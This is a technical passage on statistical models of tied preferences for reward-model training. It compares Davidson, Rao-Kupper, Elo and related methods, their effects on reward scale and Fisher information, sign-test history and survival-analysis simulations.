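Because Davidson's model preserves this ratio, ties can have no effect on the estimated gap, which some statisticians dislike. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 people prefer A, 20 prefer B and 20 report a tie. If these judgments are the only data and the tie parameter is free, both models can match all three frequencies exactly. Davidson's model gives Δ = log(60/20) = 1.10, the same as dropping the ties, and would do so even with a thousand ties. The Rao-Kupper model gives 0.90, and more ties would lower that figure. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) repeats an objection by the statistician David that draws should affect the estimated gap between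 two players, and argues that draws are not "irrelevant alternatives" to wins and losses.

The objection is weaker when many pairs share one value of ν. For any one pair, the other pairs then determine how often equal responses tie, so an unusual number of ties changes that pair's estimated Δ.

Rao and Kupper's threshold explains how a judge arrives at a tie, whereas Davidson's rules describe only the probabilities of the outcomes. In both models a tie is evidence that the rewards are close, so neither represents an annotator who sees large differences but cannot weigh them against one another.

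### When modelling ties is the same as splitting them

At ν = 1, the denominator of Davidson's formula is a perfect square:

w_A + w_B + 2√(w_A w_B) = (√w_A + √w_B)².

The square root of w_A is e^(r_A/2), so √w_A / (√w_A + √w_B) is the Bradley-Terry probability for rewards half as large, σ(Δ/2). Davidson's probabilities therefore become

P(A wins) = σ(Δ/2)²

P(tie) = 2σ(Δ/2)σ(−Δ/2)

P(B wins) = σ(−Δ/2)².

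These are the probabilities for two independent Bradley-Terry judgments with a true difference of Δ/2. If both favor the same response, that response wins, and if they disagree, the result is a tie.

With u = σ(Δ/2), the loss (negative log-likelihood) under Davidson's model with ν = 1 is −2 log u if A wins, −2 log(1 − u) if B wins, and −log u − log(1 − u) − log 2 for a tie. Apart from the constant log 2, each is twice the Bradley-Terry loss at a difference of Δ/2, with a label of 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and one half for a tie. Fitting this model is therefore the same as fitting a Bradley-Terry model with half labels for ties and then doubling the fitted differences. In the example, half labels give a difference of 0.847 and Davidson's model gives 1.69.

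Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019) published this identity for sports ratings in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*. The Elo system, which chess federations use, raises a player's rating after a better result than expected and lowers it after a worse one, counting a draw as half a point. Players had used it for decades without a stated probability for draws. Szczecinski and Djebbi showed that Elo updates are steps toward the best fit of Davidson's model at this one setting. They also noted that no threshold makes the Rao-Kupper model equivalent to Elo.

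Modelling ties with Davidson's model at ν = 1 therefore produces the same ranking of responses as splitting them into half labels, provided that nothing else in training depends on the size of the rewards or the loss. Chen and colleagues chose ν = 1 for one of their versions of DPO, which makes its loss equivalent to that of DPO with half labels and half the β.

Firth and colleagues show that, for any fixed ν, the estimated strengths depend on the results only through each item's wins plus half its ties. The score that the model predicts for a given Δ does change with ν. It is σ(Δ/2) at ν = 1 and approaches σ(Δ), as in ordinary splitting, as ν approaches zero.

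### From waiting times to tied rankings

The models so far cover only pairs. A model for longer rankings can start from survival times, because Plackett-Luce is equivalent to ranking responses by random times. Each response's time comes from an exponential distribution with a constant rate equal to the response's weight. The response with the shortest time ranks first, the next shortest ranks second, and so on. Exponential times are continuous, so no two are equal and ties cannot occur.

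*Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (Henderson, 2022) uses geometric waiting times, which are whole numbers. Each response has its own biased coin, flipped once per round, and its waiting time is the number of the round in which the coin first lands heads. Two responses tie if their coins first land heads in the same round. Baker and Scarf had independently described the same idea in 2021, mainly for pairs, and Henderson derived a likelihood formula for rankings of any length.

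Let q be a response's probability of heads in each round. In a comparison of two responses, only the first round with any heads matters:

P(A wins) = q_A(1 − q_B) / [1 − (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B)]

P(tie) = q_A q_B / [1 − (1 − q_A)(1 − q_B)].

If the probabilities of heads become very small while their ratios stay fixed, ties disappear and the model becomes Plackett-Luce.

The formulas are easier to compare with Davidson's when written in terms of odds, o = q/(1 − q). The probabilities that A wins, B wins and they tie are in the proportions o_A : o_B : o_A·o_B. The ratio of wins equals the ratio of the odds, but the tie term is a product instead of Davidson's geometric mean, so the frequency of ties depends on the overall level of the odds. If A has odds of 2 and B has odds of 1, A wins 40% of the time, B wins 20%, and they tie 40%. If the odds are 0.2 and 0.1, A still wins twice as often as B,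 but they tie only 6% of the time.

Each round works like one of the scheduled check-ups in Cox's discrete method, where a patient's weight multiplies the odds of the event. For the four patients with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, that method gave a likelihood of 8/21 that A and B had the event, given that exactly two patients did. Henderson's model gives the same 8/21 if the odds are proportional to the weights. But it also gives a probability that exactly two events happen in a round, whereas Cox's method takes the number of events as known. A tied pair of responses therefore has a likelihood below 1 and can affect the rewards. This requires the extra assumption that the odds stay the same from round to round and from one comparison to the next.

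In Henderson's model, two strong responses tie more often than two weak ones with the same ratio of odds. Bradley-Terry has no such dependence on overall strength. Henderson also gives a reversed version, in which the longest waiting time wins and weak responses tie more often. Either version would be hard to combine with DPO, which relies on everything the two responses have in common cancelling out.

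The Davidson-Luce model, by Firth and colleagues, extends Davidson's geometric mean to ties among any number of items, with a separate parameter for each size of tie. Suppose three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, and both tie parameters are 1. The outright wins then have relative chances of 4, 2 and 1, the two-way ties have √8, √4 and √2, and the three-way tie has the cube root of 8, or 2. The first response wins outright 26% of the time, and all three tie 13% of the time. To model a full ranking, the analyst applies the formula to the top group, removes that group, and repeats with the remaining items.

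This model keeps Luce's ratios among outright winners and counts a three-way tie as a third of a win for each item. But the number of possible outcomes for first place grows from 7 with three items to 1,023 with ten. Henderson notes that ties among more than four items may make the computation impractical. The geometric model avoids this problem because it has only one parameter per item and none for ties.

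### Fractional labels and graded answers

Many annotators can also say that a response is "slightly better" or "much better". Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, convert such answers into a label Z between 0 and 1. A clear preference for A might be 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. The loss is

−Z log σ(Δ) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δ),

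which is splitting extended to more than three answers.

They justify the labels without modeling how often annotators give each answer. Their only assumption is that, for any pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. They call this assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. Many of the 787 guesses were far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

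This is enough because the loss is linear in Z. Averaged over many annotators, fractional labels give the same loss as forced choices with the same population share, so they lead to the same rewards. Suppose 80% of the population prefers A. If 60% of annotators answer "better" and 40% answer "same", the average label is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches the population share. Any share of ties from 0% to 40% can produce this average, so the assumption does little to determine how often ties should occur.

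Finer labels also reduce random variation. In this example, the variance of a label is 0.16 with forced choices and 0.06 with the 60–40 mix. In a related general result, Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels that meet their assumption never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

The assumption can fail even if every annotator is honest and careful. If everyone thinks A is slightly better but considers the difference too small to report, the average label is 0.5 while the population share is 100%. The Rao-Kupper model gives a smaller gap. At Δ = 1 and θ = 3, the average label is 0.68, but 73% of annotators would pick A if they had to choose and followed even their faintest impressions. The average label would match the population share only if the annotators who reported a tie would otherwise have picked at random.

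Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. This gives the label a clear numerical meaning, but annotators then have to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own. If they all made the same error in their predictions, it would not average out.

Davidson's model offers a different justification for the half label. If the model is correct with ν = 1, a half-label fit recovers Δ/2, whereas the same fit recovers Δ if the wisdom-of-the-crowd assumption is correct and the population share follows Bradley-Terry.

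*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) extends the first justification to L possible answers and shows that fractional labels correspond to an exact likelihood only if they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each answer's probability is then the probability of a particular number of wins in L − 1 independent Bradley-Terry judgments, each with a difference of Δ/(L − 1). With five answers labeled 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the model predicts that annotators comparing equally good responses will choose "same" 37.5% of the time and each extreme answer 6.25% of the time. Real annotators may not follow this pattern.

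Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticize hand-picked labels such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strengths of preference, because the labels aren't based on any account of how annotators behave. These labels also fail Szczecinski's condition. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate thresholds on the reward difference, one for each boundary between neighboring ratings. Their model is the Rao-Kupper model when the only ratings are win, tie and loss and the thresholds are equally far from zero. Their middle category includes both pairs that are about equal and pairs the annotator is unsure about, so the model treats uncertainty as evidence that the two responses have similar rewards.

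*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns grades to individual responses instead of to the comparison between them. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a discrete scale. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, they receive equal ratings half the time. As in Henderson's model, a tie occurs when two discrete values are equal. But the training objective only raises the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating, so it doesn't use reported ties.

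### Setting the tie parameter

The simplest way to set the tie parameter is to choose it by hand. Chen and colleagues assumed that equal responses tie half the time, which gave them θ = 3 and ν = 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu tried θ at 2, 5 and 10 and kept 5, which had the highest test accuracy. At that value, equal responses tie two thirds of the time.

A value of θ that gives good test accuracy need not match how often annotators mark ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu had two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, mark ties in HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 marked 3,553 (about 2%). At θ = 5, the Rao-Kupper model predicts 3% ties even between responses whose rewards differ by 5, so this value is far too high for either labeler unless nearly all pairs have even larger reward differences.

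A wrong parameter changes the reward scale. The table shows the fitted difference for 100 judgments (60 for A, 20 for B and 20 ties), first with the parameter estimated from those judgments and then with it fixed at higher values.

| Model | Tie parameter | Predicted ties between equal responses | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | ν = 0.29 (estimated) | 22% | 1.10 |
| Davidson | ν = 1 | 50% | 1.69 |
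| Rao-Kupper | θ = 1.63 (estimated) | 24% | 0.90 |
| Rao-Kupper | θ = 3 | 50% | 1.27 |
| Rao-Kupper | θ = 5 | 67% | 1.68 |

If the tie parameter is too high, the model predicts many ties between similar responses, and it can fit data with fewer ties only by increasing the reward difference. Even at its best fit, Davidson's model with ν = 1 predicts 42 ties instead of 20.

Football results show that a wrong tie parameter can harm predictions more than ratings. Szczecinski and Djebbi studied ten seasons of the English Premier League, where about a quarter of the matches were draws. Forecasts from Davidson's model with ν = 1, the setting implicit in Elo, were particularly poor. Keeping the Elo ratings but forecasting with ν = 0.5 gave results close to those of models fitted with a lower parameter from the start. A league is a favorable case, however, because every team plays every other team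 equally often, and Firth and colleagues point out that the order of the estimated strengths is then the same for any tie parameter. Reward datasets lack this balance, so a wrong parameter could also change the order of responses.

Developers can instead estimate the parameter together with the rewards. For Davidson's model, the best ν makes the predicted number of ties equal to the observed number. Szczecinski and Djebbi also give a shortcut that needs no fitting, which is to divide the share of ties by the share of decisive results. If a quarter of matches are drawn, the estimate is 0.25/0.75, or ν = 0.33. This works for evenly matched opponents but underestimates ν when differences are large. If the true ν is 1 and the rewards in every pair differ by 2, 39% of comparisons are ties and the shortcut gives 0.65. Either method also misestimates ν if the developer has added or removed tied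 pairs, because the share of ties then reflects that selection as well as the annotators' judgments.

In a large network, joint estimation can also make the rewards and thresholds grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair between the correct thresholds, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. No finite solution is then best, because no disagreement between labels is left to limit the rewards. In one of their training runs, the thresholds kept growing until the researchers added a penalty on large values. The strength of this penalty helps determine the reward scale, so the developer still has to choose it by hand.

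A model with a single threshold also assumes that all annotators are equally likely to call equal responses a tie. Qwen marked four times as many ties as Llama in the same dataset, with the same instructions. Suppose one annotator calls equal responses a tie 20% of the time (θ = 1.5) and another does so 80% of the time (θ = 9). At Δ = 2, a tie from the first annotator should pull the difference toward zero with a strength of 0.75, and a tie from the second with only 0.44. With a shared threshold, both ties would pull with the same strength.

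A developer who knows which annotator made each judgment can estimate a threshold for each annotator. Estimating one for each prompt is harder because most prompts have only one or a few judgments. Giving every pair its own tie parameter ν would make Davidson's model equivalent to dropping ties, so the estimates have to pool information across prompts, for example through a rule that relates ν to a prompt's subject or length. If the rule is wrong, the model will treat responses to hard-to-judge prompts as equally good.

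## Mathematics: what dropping and splitting do to reward scale and information

Suppose annotators follow the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model, but the developer trains with Bradley-Terry and either drops or splits the ties. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry matches response A's share of wins, s, after ties are dropped or split, so the learned reward difference is Δ̂ = log(s / (1 − s)). The true difference is Δ.

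### The difference that Bradley-Terry learns

In the Rao-Kupper model, the probabilities that A wins, B wins and they tie are in the proportions

e^Δ(1 + θe^Δ) : (e^Δ + θ) : (θ² − 1)e^Δ.

Splitting adds half of the third number to each of the first two. The log of their ratio is then

Δ̂ = Δ + log [(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

This is Theorem 4.3 of Liu, Ge and Zhu. The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so splitting shrinks every reward difference. At θ = 3 and Δ = 1, A wins 47.5% of the time and ties 41.5%. Counting each tie as half a win gives A a score of 68.3%, and the learned difference is 0.77 instead of 1. The reduction never exceeds log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.51 at θ = 3 and 0.96 at θ = 5.

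Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that the effect can still be large in practice. In the earlier study of ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, 83.6% of pairs had an average reward difference between −0.6 and 2.94. At θ = 5, splitting removes about 44% of a very small difference and 29% of a difference of 2.94. But those ten models were trained with Bradley-Terry on forced choices, so if the theorem applies to that dataset, their differences are already too small.

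Dropping ties has the opposite effect. Only the first two proportions remain, and the log of their ratio is

Δ̂ = Δ + log [(1 + θe^Δ) / (e^Δ + θ)].

For positive Δ the added term is positive, and it approaches log θ as Δ grows. The threshold turns proportionally more of the weaker response's wins into ties, so the stronger response wins a larger share of the decisive judgments than it would under Bradley-Terry. At θ = 3 and Δ = 1, A wins 81% of them instead of 73%, and the learned difference is 1.47 instead of 1.

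Under Davidson's model, dropping ties causes no error, because the ratio of wins is e^Δ. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) explains this by rewriting the model as two steps. The first step determines whether the judgment is decisive, with a probability that depends on the size of Δ but not its sign. The second picks the winner, which is A with probability σ(Δ). Dropping ties removes the first step and leaves an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model cannot be split this way, because its threshold affects both whether there is a winner and which one it is.

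The two-step form also makes dropping ties safe for a much wider class of models than Davidson's. The first step could depend on the prompt, the annotator or the time of day, and the remaining pairs would still give the right reward difference as long as the winner of a decisive judgment follows σ(Δ).

Splitting under Davidson's model gives

Δ̂ = Δ/2 + log [(e^(Δ/2) + ν) / (1 + νe^(Δ/2))].

At ν = 1 the second term is zero and the learned difference is exactly half the true one, as the identity with half-sized rewards implies. Unlike in the Rao-Kupper model, the reduction grows without limit as the true difference grows. The table compares the results at settings where equal responses tie half the time.

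| Annotators follow | Treatment | Δ̂ at Δ = 1 | Δ̂ at Δ = 2 | Δ̂ at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | Dropping | 1.47 | 2.80 | 5.05 |
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | Splitting | 0.77 | 1.61 | 3.51 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | Dropping | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | Splitting | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

For small differences, the formulas reduce to simple factors. Let t be the probability that two equal responses tie. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties multiplies a small difference by 1 + t, and splitting them multiplies it by 1 − t². Under Davidson's model, the factors are 1 and 1 − t. If equal responses tie 10% of the time, splitting therefore shrinks the scale by 1% under the Rao-Kupper model and by 10% under Davidson's.

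Edwards (2025) argues for the smaller figure in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, using the example of two players who meet 72 times, with 32 wins for one, 8 for the other and 32 draws. Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 32 to 8, or 4. Counting draws as half wins gives scores of 48 and 24, a ratio of 2, which halves the log ratio from 1.39 to 0.69. Edwards prefers the second ratio because the same score should mean the same gap in strength, and 48 wins and 24 losses with no draws would also give a ratio of 2. Edwards therefore recommends estimating strengths from scores first and the frequency of draws afterward. On this view, splitting measures the right quantity and Davidson's model exaggerates it. The disagreement is about whether a reward difference should represent the odds of winning a decisive comparison or the odds implied by the average score.

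### When a prompt has more than two responses

Theorem 4.3 treats each pair separately, but rewards belong to individual responses, so the differences between them must add up. Suppose that A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, with θ = 3. The formula for splitting gives 0.77 for each of these gaps and 1.61 for the gap between A and C. Since 0.77 + 0.77 is 1.54, no set of rewards can match all three gaps.

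The Bradley-Terry fit is then a compromise. Arnaudo and colleagues describe what happens in general when a model does not fit the process behind the data. As the data grow, the estimates approach the values whose predicted probabilities are closest to the real ones, as measured by the KL divergence. If annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often, the compromise is 0.79 for the neighboring gaps and 1.58 for the large one. The formula is a good approximation here, but exact only when the pairs share no responses. Dropping and splitting under Davidson's model at ν = 1 avoid the problem, because they multiply every difference by the same number.

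### Are forced choices coin flips?

Theorem 4.3 applies to forced choices only if annotators pick at random between responses they would otherwise have called a tie, as Liu, Ge and Zhu assume. Under the Rao-Kupper model, a judge calls a tie when the perceived difference lies between −log θ and log θ, but that difference is rarely exactly zero. Without a tie option, the judge could instead pick A whenever the perceived difference is positive. This happens with probability σ(Δ), which is the Bradley-Terry model, so forced choice would cause no error.

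The table shows what Bradley-Terry learns from forced choices at Δ = 1 and θ = 3, depending on what annotators do when they see no clear winner.

| What annotators do with a would-be tie | Share of these ties that A wins | Δ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 50% | 0.77 |
| Follow the faint impression | 62% | 1.00 |
| Read both responses again and follow the new impression | 73% | 1.26 |
| Pick the longer response, which is A | 100% | 2.10 |
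| Pick the longer response, which is B | 0% | −0.10 |

The third row assumes that the second reading's random error is independent of the first's. These annotators examine close pairs more carefully than clear ones, so the data contain fewer mistakes than the Bradley-Terry model predicts and the learned reward difference is too large.

Breaking ties at random reduces the reward scale but never reverses the order of the responses. Breaking them by a fixed habit distorts rewards much more. If annotators always resolve ties in favor of the longer response, the learned reward difference is exactly Δ + log θ when A is longer and Δ − log θ when B is longer. The longer response gets a bonus of log θ, which is 1.10 in this example and enough to rank the worse response higher.

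An experiment could check the assumption by offering a tie button and then asking everyone who used it to choose anyway. At these settings, the theorem's premise implies that their choices would split evenly, while a judge who follows faint impressions would pick the better response 62% of the time. This gap is only 12 percentage points, but it accounts for the whole bias. Davidson's model predicts a larger lean. Under Luce's axiom, removing the tie button leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged, so the people who would have used it choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%, and forced choice again gives Bradley-Terry without bias.

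Liu, Ge and Zhu also offer an algorithm to correct the scale in existing forced-choice data. If their premise holds, a sound correction would treat the true difference as the unknown, calculate the smaller difference that the labels should show, and compare that with the labels. The published algorithm instead treats the model's current difference as already reduced, subtracts the negative bias term, and puts the larger result into the Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data and a true difference of 1, the loss is lowest when this larger number equals 0.77, which leaves the model's own difference at 0.58. The procedure would therefore reduce the true difference twice. If annotators follow their faint impressions, even a sound correction would inflate differences that were already right.

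### Which tie model do annotators follow?

All of these results assume a particular tie model, and the mathematics cannot determine which model describes real annotators. Suppose that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, and the developer fits Davidson's model to a single pair with Δ = 1, estimating ν from the data. The estimate of Δ is 1.47, the same as from dropping ties. If annotators instead follow Davidson's model with ν = 1 and the developer fits the Rao-Kupper model, the estimate is 0.67. Fitting the wrong tie model can therefore distort the reward scale as much as ignoring ties does.

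The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models predict different tie rates for lopsided pairs. If equal responses tie half the time, then for pairs in which one response gets 94% of the decisive votes, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that 25% of all votes are ties, and Davidson's model predicts 32%. For pairs with 81% of decisive votes on one side, the predictions are 42% and 44%. Distinguishing 25% from 32% takes several hundred votes, and a researcher can identify the lopsided pairs only if many people judge each one, which is rare in reward datasets.

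Work by Arnaudo and colleagues gives some evidence about an AI judge, but not about ordinary ties. Their language model compares two documents, such as cover letters, and names the features on which they differ. When it doesn't mention a feature, they treat this as a third outcome, much like a tie. They fit a two-step model related to Davidson's and report that its probabilities match held-out comparisons well. But they also say that silence about a feature signals that it seemed unimportant as much as that the documents were similar. The baseline rate of silence, expressed as a Davidson tie parameter, varied by two orders of magnitude between features. If ordinary ties varied even a fraction as much between types of prompt, a single shared parameter would fit them badly.

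### What a scale error does in later training

Only the ratio of Δ to β affects the trained model, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. The same applies to the reward margin d in DPO.

For example, a true difference of 0.14 at β = 0.1 should move an even pair to 80–20. If annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, dropping ties moves the pair to 89–11 and splitting them moves it to 74–26. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, splitting gives 67–33. Here every difference is half its true size, so lowering β to 0.05 corrects the result. Developers usually try several values of β and keep the one that works best, so they might remove the error without knowing it existed.

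A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses needs the order of the rewards, not their scale. With one tie parameter and unlimited data on separate pairs, dropping and splitting both preserve that order. Scale matters when the developer combines the learned reward with something else. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 2026 work that trains language models on moral arguments, estimates the strength of each argument with the Rao-Kupper model and subtracts a penalty for length. Halving the strengths would shift the balance between strength and length as much as doubling the penalty.

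No single β can correct an error that varies with Δ. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, dropping ties inflates very small differences by 50%, but a difference of 4 by only 26%. Changing β rescales both by the same factor, so the trained model will still overstate small differences relative to large ones.

Errors that vary between types of prompt are a more serious problem. Suppose equally good responses tie 20% of the time on coding prompts and 80% of the time on requests for poems, and annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model. Splitting keeps 96% of a small difference on the coding prompts but only 36% on the poems. With a true difference of 0.14 and β = 0.1, the coding pair moves to 79–21 and the poem pair to 62–38, when both should reach 80–20. Lowering β to 0.036 corrects the poem pair but pushes the coding pair to 98–2. Dropping inflates small differences by 20% on the coding prompts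 and 80% on the poems. Under Davidson's model, dropping would not inflate them.

Some reinforcement learning methods remove part of this error. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If splitting multiplies all rewards for that prompt by 0.36, the division cancels the factor. But two responses with rewards of 0 and 0.01 also receive the same standardized scores as two with rewards of 0 and 1, so a near-tie produces updates as strong as a clear preference does. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) leaves out the division because dividing biases updates toward prompts with little variation in reward. Without the division, scale errors that differ between prompts would remain.

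### How much information each treatment keeps

Even when a developer can correct the scale, some treatments waste judgments. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number, in this case Δ. For one judgment, it is

I(Δ) = the average, over the possible outcomes, of (the slope of the outcome's log-probability with respect to Δ)².

An outcome is informative about Δ if its probability changes quickly as Δ changes. With n independent judgments and a good estimator, the standard error of the estimate of Δ is about 1/√(nI), where I is the information per judgment. Doubling I therefore halves the number of judgments needed to reach the same standard error.

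In the Rao-Kupper model, the slope for a tie is P(B wins) − P(A wins). When the responses are equal, the slope is zero, and a tie carries no information about which one is better. At Δ = 2 and θ = 3, the slope is −0.67. A is likely to win there, so a tie is strong evidence that the difference is smaller than 2. Ties make up 25% of the judgments at that point but contribute 53% of the information.

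The table shows how much information each treatment keeps, as a percentage of what the three-outcome likelihood provides when the tie parameter is known. The percentages assume that the developer also knows how to convert the learned difference back to the true one.

| Treatment | Rao-Kupper, Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Davidson, Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half labels | 100% | 98% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
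| Dropping | 100% | 65% | 30% | 100% | 89% | 65% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 51% | 53% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Forced choice by faint impression | 89% | 72% | 50% | 200% | 167% | 107% |

Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties loses no information about the reward difference Δ when the responses are equal, but it loses 70% when Δ = 2. To estimate a difference of 2 with a standard error of 0.2, a developer would need about 120 judgments with the full likelihood and about 400 with the ties dropped. Ties contribute 53% of the information, and the rest of the loss occurs because wins become less informative when the number of ties is unknown. Response A wins 94% of the decisive judgments, and a rate so close to 100% makes it hard to tell whether the true difference is 2 or somewhat more.

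Splitting ties with half labels keeps nearly all the information about the true difference Δ. Under Davidson's model with a known tie parameter ν, it loses none, because wins plus half the ties contain all the information about Δ. Half labels distort the reward scale, but a developer who knows ν can recover the true differences.

Coin flips give the same average result as half labels but lose half of the information at Δ = 0, because each flip adds randomness unrelated to the responses. When the responses are equal, the share of information lost equals the share of ties, so flipping would lose 20% if 20% of comparisons were ties.

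The last row compares offering a tie button with forcing a choice, where annotators who would have declared a tie must give a new answer. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the tie button yields more information, even if annotators faithfully report their faintest impressions, because a tie shows that the perceived difference was small and a forced choice does not. Under Davidson's model with Luce's axiom, forcing a choice yields more information, because the judgments that would have been ties favor the better response 73% of the time at Δ = 1. Whether a tie button helps therefore depends on the same unanswered question about annotators. If forced choices on close pairs are coin flips, the button is better under both models.

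Treating the tie parameter θ as known favors the three-outcome likelihood. If a developer had to estimate both θ and Δ from the same pair at Δ = 2, the likelihood would keep only 53% of the information in the table's baseline. When thousands of pairs share one θ, estimating it loses almost no information. But if θ varies between prompts in ways the developer has not modeled, the likelihood loses much of its advantage over dropping ties.

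Reducing detailed ratings to wins, losses and ties loses information too. Chen, Chakraborty and Bhadra (2026), in *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences*, give an example in which A, B and C receive ratings of 0, 5 and 4. Comparisons show that B beat both of the others, but not that C came much closer than A. For their model of joint ratings, they prove that replacing ratings with a ranking loses Fisher information about every parameter whenever the scale has at least three levels, even if the ranking keeps all ties. So when annotators rate responses separately, converting their ratings to comparisons loses information that no treatment of ties can recover.

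### An older answer from the sign test

Statisticians compared dropping, splitting and flipping long before reward models existed. The sign test counts how often the first measurement in a pair is higher and how often the second is, to check whether the two outcomes are equally likely. Applied to preferences, it can show whether people favor A over B. Its power is the probability of detecting a real preference.

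Dixon and Mood recommended in 1946 counting half of the ties for each side, but Dixon and Massey recommended in 1951 leaving them out. Hemelrijk (1952), in *A Theorem on the Sign Test When Ties Are Present*, proved that leaving them out gives the more powerful test. Suppose that 30 of 100 people prefer A, 14 prefer B and 56 report a tie. Without the ties, A has 30 wins out of 44, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 2.3% of the time. With the ties divided, A has 58 out of 100, and the figure is 13%. Dividing the ties weakens the test because the result is compared with 100 coin tosses, although 56 of the judgments were split evenly by design and did not vary. Hemelrijk's theorem is not an argument against half labels in themselves, because the loss of power comes from assuming too much variation.

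In 1955, Putter showed that assigning ties at random reduces both the exact power of the test and its efficiency in large samples. In the same example, only about one in four sets of coin flips would produce a significant result at the 5% level. Putter's result agrees with the Fisher information at Δ = 0, where dropping ties keeps all the information and assigning them by coin flip loses a fraction equal to the fraction of ties.

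Putter also proposed a test that divides the difference between wins and losses by the square root of their sum. Krauth (1973), in *An Asymptotic UMP Sign Test in the Presence of Ties*, proved that in large samples no test with the same false-alarm rate is more powerful. Putter's statistic does not depend on the number of ties, so the best large-sample test of whether A and B differ gains nothing from them.

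Bian, McAleer and Wong (2010), in *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties*, object that dropping ties wastes information. Their test uses the number of ties to decide how large a lead must be to be significant. In simulated samples of ten judgments, with a 40% chance of a plus, 10% of a minus and 50% of a tie, it detected the preference 31% of the time, compared with 19% for the sign test. But with ten judgments, only two results are significant under their test and not under the sign test: six wins, three ties and one loss, and four wins, six ties and no losses. The sign test gives each a p-value of 6.25%, just above the 5% limit, so the extra power comes from a slightly looser standard. In large samples, once the researcher estimates the tie rate from the data, their statistic becomes the same as Putter's.

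The sign test's rationale for dropping ties does not apply to reward training, because the test checks only whether Δ is zero, and a tie favors neither side on that question. A reward model has to learn how large Δ is, and when Δ is far from zero, ties can supply more than half of the information about its size. Bian and colleagues report a related distinction by the statistician Wittkowski, who held that ties are worth including if they come from rounding but carry no valuable information if they are inherent in the phenomenon. An annotator with a perceptual threshold rounds small differences to zero, and this is the case in which dropping ties loses the most information.

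## Simulations in which the true answer is known

The results on dropping and splitting ties mostly assume unlimited data. Simulations with known rewards or death rates, repeated thousands of times, show how a method performs with 50 or 500 observations. The method's bias is its average estimate minus the true value, and its root-mean-square error combines the bias with the random variation between datasets. Simulations also measure the coverage of confidence intervals, which is the percentage of datasets in which the interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

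Most simulations of ties come from survival statistics. The effect to be estimated is the difference in score between two subjects or groups, and it corresponds to the reward difference Δ.

### Survival times with many ties

In *Validity and Efficiency of Approximation Methods for Tied Survival Times*, Hertz-Picciotto and Rockhill (1997) generated failure times for two groups of 25, 50, 250 or 500 subjects each. They sorted the times into intervals that contained an average of 2.5, 5 or 10 failures, then fitted the Cox model in three ways. Breslow's method tended to underestimate the effect and the Kalbfleisch-Prentice method tended to overestimate it, and both errors grew as ties became more common. Efron's method had a bias below 2% with 25 subjects per group and below 1% with more than 50. Coverage was between 94% and 96% for all three methods, except with the heaviest ties in the smallest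 groups.

Breslow's method can do much worse. *Modeling of Clinical Phenotypes Assessed at Discrete Study Visits* (Huang, Varadhan and Carlson, 2019) studies conditions such as frailty, which doctors detect only at clinic visits that may be years apart. Its main simulation was of a trial with visits after two, four and six years, so every event was recorded at one of three times. The table shows some of the results for trials of 500 people, with 10,000 trials simulated for each effect.

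| True effect | Breslow: bias | Breslow: coverage | Efron: bias | Efron: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.031 | 96.1% | 0.002 | 94.7% |
| 1 | −0.115 | 90.3% | −0.006 | 95.1% |
| 2 | −0.378 | 27.7% | −0.033 | 94.5% |

Breslow's intervals became less reliable with more data. With 2,000 people, their coverage fell to 71% at an effect of 1 and almost to zero at an effect of 2, because a larger sample narrows the interval without reducing the bias.

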